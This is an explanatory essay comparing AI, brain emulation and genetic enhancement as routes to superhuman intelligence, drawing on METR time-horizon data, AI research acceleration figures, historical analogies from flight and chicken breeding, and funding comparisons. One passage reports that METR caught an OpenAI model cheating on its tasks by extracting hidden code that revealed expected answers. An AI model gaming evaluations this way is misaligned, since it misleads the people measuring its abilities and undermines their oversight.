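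Some knowledge of the brain therefore helped AI, but most of it dates from before 1965 and concerns single cells or the early stages of vision. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a reason why so little might be enough. To understand a whole brain, scientists would have to explain its learning algorithms, everything it has learned with them, and the biological machinery that runs them. Someone building a brain-inspired AI needs to understand only the learning algorithms. Similarly, machine learning programmers can already write a short program that trains a network whose inner workings they don't understand.

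The argument depends on the brain having compact learning algorithms that people could identify. Bostrom's evidence of a flexible cortex supports this, but other parts of the brain contain much inborn structure, some of which may be necessary for motivation or social understanding. "Infinitely" is also too strong, because neuroscientists haven't found the algorithms yet. Present AI supports the more general claim that engineers can build a capable system without understanding what it has learned. It doesn't test the claim about brain-inspired AI, because transformers don't use the brain's algorithms. Hanson is less optimistic and has argued that writing the software for a mind may be harder than copying one.

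### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares them with people by the length of task they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, times them, and fits a curve for the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

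The measure has nearly run out of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added this warning in May, along with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) caught the model cheating, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

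Time horizons are measured mostly on self-contained software problems that a program can mark, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two-day job. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

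The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, a score of 167. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that every five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the 17-point difference would mean a tenfold increase in about a year. The index is useful for comparing models, but no score on it marks superhuman intelligence.

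ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The 62.7% score is the fair comparison with other models, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the result depends on the harness. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and success at unfamiliar games is not evidence of superhuman ability in law or biology.

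LeCun, who remains one of the best-known sceptics, has said that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His claim is becoming harder to test because companies keep adding images, tools and reinforcement learning to language models. If such a system reached human level, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still a language model.

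The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful forecasters, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts answered in April and May, before Astra's release, and the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecast is still evidence that many informed people expect a long gap between excellent test scores and AI that can do nearly every job.

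### Must AI automate AI research first?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a sequence of stages between present AI and superhuman AI. The first is an automated coder, which can do all the programming at an AI company. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments, and so automates all AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better at this work than any person. The fourth is an AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every intellectual task, and the last is superintelligence. In this forecast, AI research is automated before most other work because AI companies want to automate it and because doing so speeds up everything that follows.

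Automated AI research does not strictly have to come before superhuman AI. A superhuman AI would almost certainly be able to do AI research, so this ability should arrive no later than superhuman AI. But the two could arrive at the same time if human researchers found a design that improved all of an AI's abilities at once. Human researchers could also build superhuman AI with ordinary software tools, given enough time. Automated AI research also does not guarantee superhuman AI, because progress could stall for lack of chips or real-world experiments.

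The early stages of the sequence are partly under way. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Its later figures suggest that such systems are still unreliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that agents succeeded on their own at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents were good at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%).

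Naam applies a stricter standard to the same kind of data. He calculates that agents at OpenAI are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for faulty instructions and tools, and agents at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the difference is that METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap, so test scores alone are a poor guide to how much research AI can take over.

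Anthropic measures the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The figure was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Todd extrapolates from this that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that almost full automation is plausible by the end of that year. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the quarter of research that is easiest to hand over may be a poor guide to the rest.

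A better test is whether AI research has become faster. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) Six weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in another recent Anthropic system card because METR included unreleased models.

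METR's main estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Staff reported that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Researchers who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments.

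Outsiders can't determine exactly how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help competitors go faster. He also said that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". A substantial acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but whether it has reached a factor of two is uncertain. Most of it comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

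Even a true doubling would not show that AI progress is about to run away. Suppose human researchers alone would progress at pace $b$, and AI adds a fraction $g$ of whatever the current pace is. The total pace $p$ then satisfies

$$p = b + gp, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{b}{1-g}$$

With $g = 0.5$, progress is twice as fast and stays that way. The formula gives a steady pace unless $g$ reaches 1, at which point the feedback can keep accelerating. Better AI may raise $g$ over time, so a doubling today could either hold steady or lead to continued acceleration.

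Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first step, since a moderate improvement in AI has added a lot of labour. The second is less certain because researchers also need chips to run experiments. A doubling without a shortage of chips counts against the strongest claims about this bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. He adds that some improvements might work only in larger models, so automated researchers would have to wait for more hardware to discover them. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that it would lead to superintelligence.

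Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, now expects this kind of runaway progress in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). For that to happen, AI would soon have to get much better at deciding which research is worth doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

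## Is it easier to build a mind than to copy or upgrade one?

AI is well ahead of brain emulation and human enhancement, but its lead does not show that building a mind is the easiest task. Three writers have each compared a different pair of routes. Hanson thought copying a brain might be easier than designing an intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought designing one would be easier than upgrading a brain. Benson-Tilsen thinks upgrading a brain is easier than copying one. These comparisons form a circle, so at least one of the writers is wrong unless they have different goals in mind.

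### Porting a mind that nobody understands

Hanson argued in 1994 that emulation could come first if AI turned out to be very hard. His argument has four premises:

1. Designing an intelligent system from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people could attempt.
2. Computers will match the brain's computing power well before anyone can write such a system.
3. A brain consists of small units that researchers can model well enough without knowing how the whole brain works.
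4. Researchers can scan a brain in enough detail to fill in those models.

If all four are true, people should be able to run a copied brain before they can write a program as intelligent as a person.

Hanson based the claim about small units on physics. Each part of a brain directly affects only what is near it and can be described in finite detail. Brain states also survive small disturbances. So a good enough model of each unit should exist, and a brain model built from these unit models should behave broadly like the original, though not in every detail.

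Around 2010 a small team of hobbyists copied a computer chip in much this way. They photographed the 6502, a processor from 1975, traced its roughly 3,500 transistors from the pictures and simulated them. The simulated chip could run old video games such as *Donkey Kong*. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording analysed the simulated chip with standard neuroscience methods, which largely failed to reveal how it processed information. People can therefore copy a machine that those methods can't explain, as Hanson's comparison requires.

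A chip is much easier to copy than a brain, though. Engineers designed its transistors and know the rules they follow, and photographs show nearly everything that matters about them. Anyone can run a real 6502 beside the simulation and compare the two. Neuroscientists have none of these advantages with a brain, and their scans destroy it. In Hanson's comparison with porting software, they don't yet know the programming language. Hanson conceded that a good enough model of the brain's units might be hard to find, and three decades later nobody has one even for the worm's 300 neurons.

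His expectation about hardware was more accurate. By Bostrom's estimates, the largest computers matched the human brain's processing power sometime between 2005 and the following decade, when no AI was close to human level. In Hanson's scenario, emulation could have overtaken AI then, but it didn't because researchers lacked the necessary models and scans.

It is harder to judge whether AI was as difficult as Hanson supposed. He pointed out that computers might beat people at many specific tasks long before they reached human level, so high test scores alone don't refute him. But he considered only writing the software for a mind or porting it from a brain. AI developers have instead trained it, so they don't have to understand the finished program, which is the advantage Hanson had attributed to uploading. Their raw material was also much easier to get, since people had already put trillions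 of words into digital form, while nobody has recorded a human brain in the necessary detail.

### The bird and the airliner

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) predicts that building AI will prove easier than enhancing the human brain, just as it is easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a living bird or graft jet engines onto it. Scaling up the bird stands for genetic or medical enhancement, and grafting on engines stands for brain implants. The draft became a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

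The argument needs three premises:

1. Superhuman intelligence is as far beyond a human brain as a 747 is beyond a bird.
2. People who upgrade a living thing face restrictions that people who build a machine do not.
3. Over such a distance, these restrictions cost more than it is worth to start with something that already works.

The strength of the bird-to-747 analogy depends on how strict the restrictions on the upgrade are. In the strictest version, the bird must be able to live and fly at every stage, never come to harm, and end up matching the 747's size, speed and load.

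Some changes are very difficult for evolution because every stage must be viable. The chapter describes how evolution locks old parts in place once other parts depend on them. Certain genes control the layout of an embryo by determining when many other genes switch on. A mutation in one of these can produce a fruit-fly embryo that is normal except that it has no head. Many such genes are the same in flies and people, because almost any change to them would have been fatal. A machine's designer can instead discard the old layout and start again.

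But living things can change a great deal in viable steps. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in volume over about three million years, even though every generation had to survive and have children. Dinosaurs evolved into birds under the same constraint. So the need for each step to be viable makes upgrading slower and rules out some designs, but it still allows large improvements.

The rule against harm prevents most enhancement experiments, which is a serious practical disadvantage. An aircraft builder can crash a hundred models, and an AI company can delete a hundred failed ones, but nobody may ethically try a hundred risky brain treatments on people to see which works. This limit is ethical rather than biological, however, and animal breeders have often ignored it.

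The most important condition is that the bird must match the 747. Suppose a bird keeps its shape but becomes $L$ times as long. Its weight grows with $L^3$ and its wing area only with $L^2$, so each square metre of wing has to support $L$ times as much weight. Lift per square metre rises with the square of the speed, so the bird must fly $\sqrt{L}$ times as fast. The power it needs for each kilogram of its weight rises in proportion to its speed:

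$$\frac{\text{weight}}{\text{wing area}} \propto L, \qquad \text{speed} \propto \sqrt{L}, \qquad \frac{\text{power}}{\text{weight}} \propto \sqrt{L}$$

A large bustard, one of the heaviest birds that can fly, weighs about 18 kg. A 747 can take off at more than 300,000 kg, roughly 17,000 times as much. To weigh as much as the 747, the bustard would have to be about 25 times as long, and it would need about five times as much power per kilogram to fly. Muscle does not become more powerful per kilogram in larger animals, so the bird could not take off. Its bones would also fail, because as its length $L$ increases, their strength grows with $L^2$ but their load grows with $L^3$. Jet engines would supply enough power, but the skeleton would still be too weak.

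No one knows of a similar law for minds, and the closest equivalent concerns speed. Yudkowsky notes that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. By his calculation, physics would allow a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one and does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Breeding or drugs could not give living nerves that speed, just as they could not give a bustard the power of a jet engine. Yudkowsky's comparison is therefore a good one if superhuman intelligence requires enormous speed, but biology may have much more room for improvement if the requirement is better ideas at ordinary speed.

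Yudkowsky thinks intelligence could improve greatly in quality as well as speed. He describes differences in IQ as "millimetre height differences among a species of giants", and places everyone from the village idiot to Einstein within a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. On that view, even someone with an IQ of 205 would be only slightly smarter than everyone else. But nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence from amoebas to people, so the size of the dot is a guess. The value of added intelligence also depends on its use. Small differences between people have large effects in science, where a few researchers solve problems that defeat everyone else.

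### What set the date of powered flight?

Engineers built large aircraft long before anyone understood how birds fly. Stewart (1996), in *The Mystery of Flight*, reported that scientists were only then close to working out how animals fly, 26 years after the 747 entered service. Engineers did not need a full theory of their own wings either. In 1925 the British theorist Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing produces lift, according to the magazine *Flying*. Others had by then solved the problem for practical purposes.

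Copying a bird closely is still difficult. Scientific American describes PigeonBot, a flying robot whose designers filmed pigeons to learn how they fold their wings. The robot controls 20 feathers on each wing through two joints. Its feathers have to come from real birds because the designers had no artificial ones that worked as well.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date of powered flight was set by the power of engines relative to their weight, not by knowledge of birds. He guessed this before looking at any data, then found that the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft came close to bird muscle in power per kilogram. His research assistant collected figures for other engines, mostly from before 1910. A graph of these figures shows engines improving steadily and powered flight arriving around the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo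 concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

He lists several gaps in the data. His assistant could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam-engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the engines may have been about twice as good as they appear. The figure for bird muscle comes from one species, though he says that halving or doubling it would make little difference.

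A more basic objection is that engine power and knowledge can replace each other. In level flight, the power that an aircraft needs per kilogram is

$$\frac{P}{m} = \frac{g\,v}{\eta\,(L/D)}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $v$ the aircraft's speed, $\eta$ the efficiency of its propellers, and $L/D$ its lift divided by its drag. Rough values for the Wrights' aircraft are 13 metres a second, 70% efficiency and a lift-to-drag ratio of 7. These give 26 watts per kilogram, or about 9 kilowatts for an aircraft of 340 kg including its pilot, almost exactly the output of their 12-horsepower engine. The brothers would have needed 40% more power with propellers of 50% efficiency, and twice as much with double the drag. Their knowledge of wings and propellers therefore reduced the engine power they needed.

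That knowledge came partly from birds. According to Greydanus's *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020), the German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who flew gliders in the 1890s, was the first to realise how much the cross-section of a wing matters. He first studied storks' wings, then improved his designs through repeated trials. The Wrights steered by twisting their aircraft's wings, an idea they got from watching birds. "It is possible to fly without motors, but not without knowledge & skill," Wilbur Wright wrote in a 1900 letter reproduced in Apologetics Press' *Designed to Fly*.

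A good engine was not enough for powered flight. In 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed little more than the Wrights'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

An engine as good as bird muscle wasn't strictly necessary for flight either. In 1977 a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Condor*, an extremely light aircraft, around a course of about a mile. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best produces roughly a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. Better materials and a very efficient design made up the difference, but this happened 74 years after the Wrights flew.

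A weaker form of Kokotajlo's claim about the decade survives these objections. Langley's failure shows that somebody still had to solve control, but several groups were working on it, and Alberto Santos-Dumont flew an aeroplane in Paris in 1906. The *Gossamer Condor* shows that engine power was helpful but not a prerequisite. A strong engine let people fly with what they knew in 1903, without the knowledge and materials of the 1970s that a weak engine would have required.

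Kokotajlo suggests that computing power could play the same part in AI. He adds that enlarging a bad design does not make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. But with such an engine, many more designs would work, including crude ones, so someone would find a working one sooner.

This reasoning undermines the argument that AI must be hard to build because the brain is complicated. Evolution would tend to produce complicated brains even if simple ones ten times the size would work as well. A huge brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, and an animal that needed ten times the experience to learn would probably die before it had learned enough. Kokotajlo therefore asks whether a brain feature that AI lacks is necessary for AI, and whether it would remain out of reach even when developers had far more computing power.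 If the answer to either question is no, the feature is not a reason to think that AI is far away.

People learn from much less data than AI models do. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 150 million by the age of 20, while the language model Chinchilla was trained on several thousand times as much text. AI models have become very capable despite this inefficiency, just as aeroplanes fly despite using energy less efficiently than birds. But it could still matter for tasks where little data exists, such as running a particular company for ten years. Kokotajlo thought this was one of the better arguments against advanced AI arriving early.

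He also proposed a milestone for AI that would correspond to matching bird muscle: enough computing power to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Thirty years is about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds. With Bostrom's range for the brain's computing power, the training would take

$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{17}) \times (9.5 \times 10^8) \approx 10^{23} \text{ to } 10^{26} \text{ operations}.$$

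Chinchilla's training in 2022 used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is above the bottom of the range, and the largest training runs have probably passed the top since. Kokotajlo sets out an optimistic view in which the remaining details should take no more than a few years after the milestone. Those years are nearly over if the low estimate is right, but have only just begun if the high one is. Measured by the number of connections, known AI models have not reached the milestone, because they have at most trillions of weights and a human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, so the comparison with flight does not yet give a clear test of AI.

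He calls flight weak evidence and wants to know whether other inventions with a biological counterpart followed the same pattern. Some of the best evidence against that pattern comes from farming.

### A case where upgrading won

The University of Alberta describes an experiment that compared three strains of broiler, the chickens that farmers raise for meat. Two strains dated from 1957 and 1978, and nobody had selectively bred them since. The other was a commercial strain from 2005. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised 180 chicks of each strain on the same modern feed, as The Poultry Site's *Growth, Efficiency and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978 and 2005* (2014) explains. The differences in weight were therefore mostly genetic:

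| Strain | Average weight at 56 days | Compared with 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 1.0 |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 4.6 |

Weight rose by about 3.3% a year between 1957 and 1978 and 3.1% a year between 1978 and 2005, so the improvement hardly slowed over half a century of selection. If the standard deviation of weight among the 1957 birds was 12% of their average (an assumed figure), the average bird of 2005 was about 30 standard deviations heavier. Benson-Tilsen's goal for human intelligence is a much smaller gain of seven standard deviations, and the birds show that a target isn't necessarily out of reach because it is far outside a species' present range.

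Nobody can build a chicken from scratch, so the breeders had to start with existing ones. They also wanted more of something that chickens already had. Yudkowsky's chapter explains why selection is good at increasing existing traits but bad at creating new machinery. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half of a population, only one animal in 1,024 will have them all. So complex adaptations can't differ much between members of a species. Robins all have wings, for example, but vary in how smooth their feathers are. Breeders can select robins for smoother feathers or heavier bodies, but not for jet engines, because no robin has any part of one.

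Chickens are also unusually easy to improve. A hen can produce 120 offspring a year and a cockerel close to 1,000, so breeders can be very choosy. A cow may have one calf a year, and cattle have improved much less. People reproduce even more slowly. If the chicken breeders managed one generation a year, they bred 48 generations. That many human generations would take about 1,200 years at 25 years each, or 24 years in a laboratory that could produce a generation of embryos every six months.

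The breeders could weigh their birds in every generation to check whether selection was working. Scientists couldn't measure the intelligence of embryos in a laboratory, so they would have to rely on a genetic score for many generations. If the score stopped predicting intelligence after the third round, they would not find out until the children from the last round grew up.

Breeders also accepted harm to the birds. Fast-growing broilers are prone to leg and heart problems, and farmers have to restrict how much breeding birds eat. According to The Poultry Site, selection had unintended consequences that future breeding may need to address. Parents would not accept comparable side effects in their children, so scientists would have to slow down or select for health at the same time.

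Selection does not always work as well as it did in broilers. Breeders have selected racehorses for speed for about three centuries, but Secretariat's time in the 1973 Kentucky Derby remained the record for more than fifty years. Racehorses may be close to what muscle, bone and lungs allow, whereas the chickens of 1957 were far below the maximum weight for a chicken. People who wanted to travel much faster than a horse built trains and cars.

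Human intelligence could resemble either case. The thousands of small genetic differences between people suggest that, as with chicken weight, much variation remains unused. If so, upgrading is a reasonable way to produce many people at or somewhat above the level of the greatest scientists. A mind that knows every field and thinks thousands of times faster is more like a 747, and no amount of existing variation would be enough to produce it.

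### Starting from a brain that works

Benson-Tilsen compares enhancement with emulation. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he calls emulation a "0-to-1 move", because its builders have to create a working mind where there was none. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain emulation is not a working mind until almost every part of it works.
2. Enhancement begins with a normal human brain and only has to improve it.
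3. It is harder to get a complicated system working for the first time than to improve one that already works.

He concludes that emulation is more difficult, more speculative and riskier than the alternatives that modify a living brain.

Benson-Tilsen's main practical reason is that the builders of an emulation would get little useful feedback. Testing the whole emulation would be extremely expensive. Testing each part separately is cheaper, but the builders would often not know what a correct part should do. They have some understanding of what happens in a neuron within one second, but much less of processes that take longer than five seconds. He thinks these slow processes are essential to the kind of thinking that matters, and that most people who work on emulation have too many other problems to study them.

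Geneticists can use data from billions of living people to develop genetic scores for intelligence. These scores would not help anyone design a brain, but they are enough to choose between embryos. Like porting a mind or training a neural network, enhancement can therefore succeed without an explanation of how intelligence works.

Benson-Tilsen is right that an emulation's builders have no working mind to start from, but they can test their methods on simpler animals, as the builders of the 2024 fly model did. Emulating a mouse would be a much stronger test before anyone tried a human. These intermediate steps are expensive, but they mean builders don't have to go straight from no working emulation to a human one.

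AI's progress is evidence against the claim that starting from nothing is harder. AI developers had no working mind to modify either, and they have got further than anyone else. They could do so because their unfinished systems were useful. A network that could only read handwritten digits was useful in 1989, as was a program that translated imperfectly in 2017. Developers could measure each version within days and try again. The pioneers of flight had a similar advantage, since they could learn about wings and steering by flying gliders without an engine. But an unfinished human emulation might be a damaged mind, of little use to anyone and possibly in distress.

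How quickly people can test each improvement may therefore matter more than whether they start with a working mind. Enhancement is slow to test when it begins with embryos. Treatments for adults would give faster feedback, but none yet has a large effect. Enhancement may also reach its limits sooner. Benson-Tilsen notes that a living brain has to fit in a skull, whereas an emulation could use as much hardware as its owner could supply. Enhancement may therefore be easier at the start, and emulation easier to extend later.

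### How far AI's lead settles the matter

Yudkowsky made the most successful forecast of the three. He thought people would end up pursuing AI, and so far they have. He was less accurate about how it would work. He compared early researchers' faith in networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy, but nearly all leading AI systems now use such networks. His complaint that the researchers had no good reason to expect intelligence from them may have been fair, even though the method eventually worked. In the same chapter, he warned that more computing power would make it easier to build AI by combining poorly understood techniques. That describes what happened better than his picture of engineers assembling a 747 to a precise design.

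Language models are not built entirely from scratch either, because they learn from an enormous record of human writing, including explanations, arguments and worked solutions. This is not emulation, since the models reproduce none of the brain's internal workings, but developers would have had a much harder task without that record. So AI's success is evidence that learning from what people write is easier than copying their brains. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to design a mind without human examples.

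The three arguments are compatible if each applies to a different goal. Upgrading is ahead if the goal is children slightly more intelligent than their parents would otherwise have had, because companies already sell embryo selection. Building is ahead for making a system that can do most intellectual work and then keep improving. Copying is not ahead for either goal, though it remains the only way to preserve a particular person's mind in a computer.

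Being ahead is still not the same as being easier. Suppose a route needs $D$ units of work in total and people do $E$ units a year. It will take

$$T = \frac{D}{E}$$

years to finish. If AI received 1,000 times as much work each year as emulation, it would arrive in a tenth of the time even if it needed 100 times as much work altogether. People have in fact put far more money and effort into AI than into emulation or strong enhancement, so its lead is compatible with AI being the harder problem. The failure to emulate a worm is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it would be if thousands of well-funded engineers had spent a decade trying.

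## Does the way technologies usually improve favour one route?

AI has received far more money and effort than brain emulation or human enhancement, and the way technologies usually improve may explain why. Most technologies advance through many small changes, and people can sell or use early versions long before anyone perfects them. Early steam engines wasted nearly all their fuel, but mine owners bought them to pump water out of coal mines, which gave engineers a reason to build better ones. By this argument, a route whose half-finished versions are useful will attract money and practical experience along the way, and should succeed sooner than a route that is useful only once complete.

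A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $D$ be the total cost of completing a route, $x$ the share of the work already done, and $F$ the yearly funding from governments and donors. Let $R$ be the yearly revenue that a finished version would supply for further research, and suppose that revenue rises in proportion to progress. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{F + Rx}{D}, \qquad T = \frac{D}{R}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{R}{F}\right)$$

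where $T$ is the time to completion. If the route costs $100 billion and donors give $1 billion a year, it takes 100 years without any revenue. With $R$ at $20 billion, it takes about 15. A route with that much revenue could cost six times as much and still finish before the one without any.

In the model, money buys progress at a constant price, and the revenue goes to whatever is holding the route back. In practice, firms improve what their customers will pay for, which may not be the missing prerequisite.

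Solar panels and fusion power fit the argument well. Solar cells were far too expensive for ordinary use in 1958, but satellites needed them, and later so did pocket calculators and remote telephones. Their price has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s. Fusion research is about as old, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity. The atomic bomb is a counterexample. A partly built bomb is useless, yet the United States spent about $2 billion and finished one in roughly three years because it feared that Germany would build one first. An all-or-nothing route can therefore come first if a rich sponsor wants the result badly enough.

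### What the unfinished versions are worth

AI now sells at every stage of its development, but investors and governments lost interest more than once between the 1960s and the 1990s, after programs failed to do what their developers had promised. The argument therefore explains AI's progress since 2012 much better than its progress in earlier decades.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, close to the $725 billion they had planned in the spring. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. By contrast, the 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the transition to AI puts funding for brain emulation at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on it.

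If emulation gets $30 million, the four companies spend about 24,000 times as much. This exaggerates the gap, because their spending includes data centres that serve customers and some buildings that have nothing to do with AI. Even if only a fiftieth of that spending were comparable with research funding, AI would still receive nearly 500 times as much as emulation.

Emulation's problem is that a partial emulation has little commercial value. The world has the money, since Schons's rough figure of $100 billion for a first human connectome is about what the four companies spend in seven weeks. A good model of a mouse brain might help drug companies choose which compounds to test, and models of fly brains already help biologists understand circuits, but these are scientific uses, paid for from research budgets. No partial emulation can do a person's job, so most of the economic value would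 come only with a complete human emulation.

Human enhancement does offer small gains along the way. Parents already pay for embryo selection, and choosing among ten embryos might add about 7 IQ points. This gives companies a reason to improve their genetic scores, but the main obstacle to much larger gains is getting the chemical marking of laboratory-made eggs and sperm right. People who can't have children are a separate market for that work, so it doesn't depend on demand for more intelligent children. Brain implants also have paying customers at an early stage, though patients need them to move or speak again.

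AI's revenue does not yet cover its growth. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Some of the money for AI therefore depends on investors' hopes for later versions. If investors gave up those hopes, AI companies would have to rely on what customers pay for current versions, which would still be far more than emulation receives.

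### How soon builders learn what works

Builders also learn what to fix from useful early versions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch's index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times after a rival overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A human generation takes about 25 years, long enough for 186 leaders at that pace.

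These two figures measure different things. Several companies develop models at the same time, so a new model can take the lead every seven weeks even if each company needs many months to build one. But developers can try out many changes on small models within days, so they don't have to wait for a finished model.

Progress in enhancement isn't entirely tied to the length of a generation either. Geneticists improve their scores with data from living adults, so only the final check requires waiting for the selected children to grow up. The wait is a serious problem mainly for repeated selection.

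Feedback in brain emulation gets slower as the brains get bigger. Researchers can record and scan a larval zebrafish, find that a model fails and start again with another fish. With a mouse, each new attempt would take years, and with a human brain perhaps a decade.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the use of history

All of this assumes that the history of technology is a fair guide to the creation of minds. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, which are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

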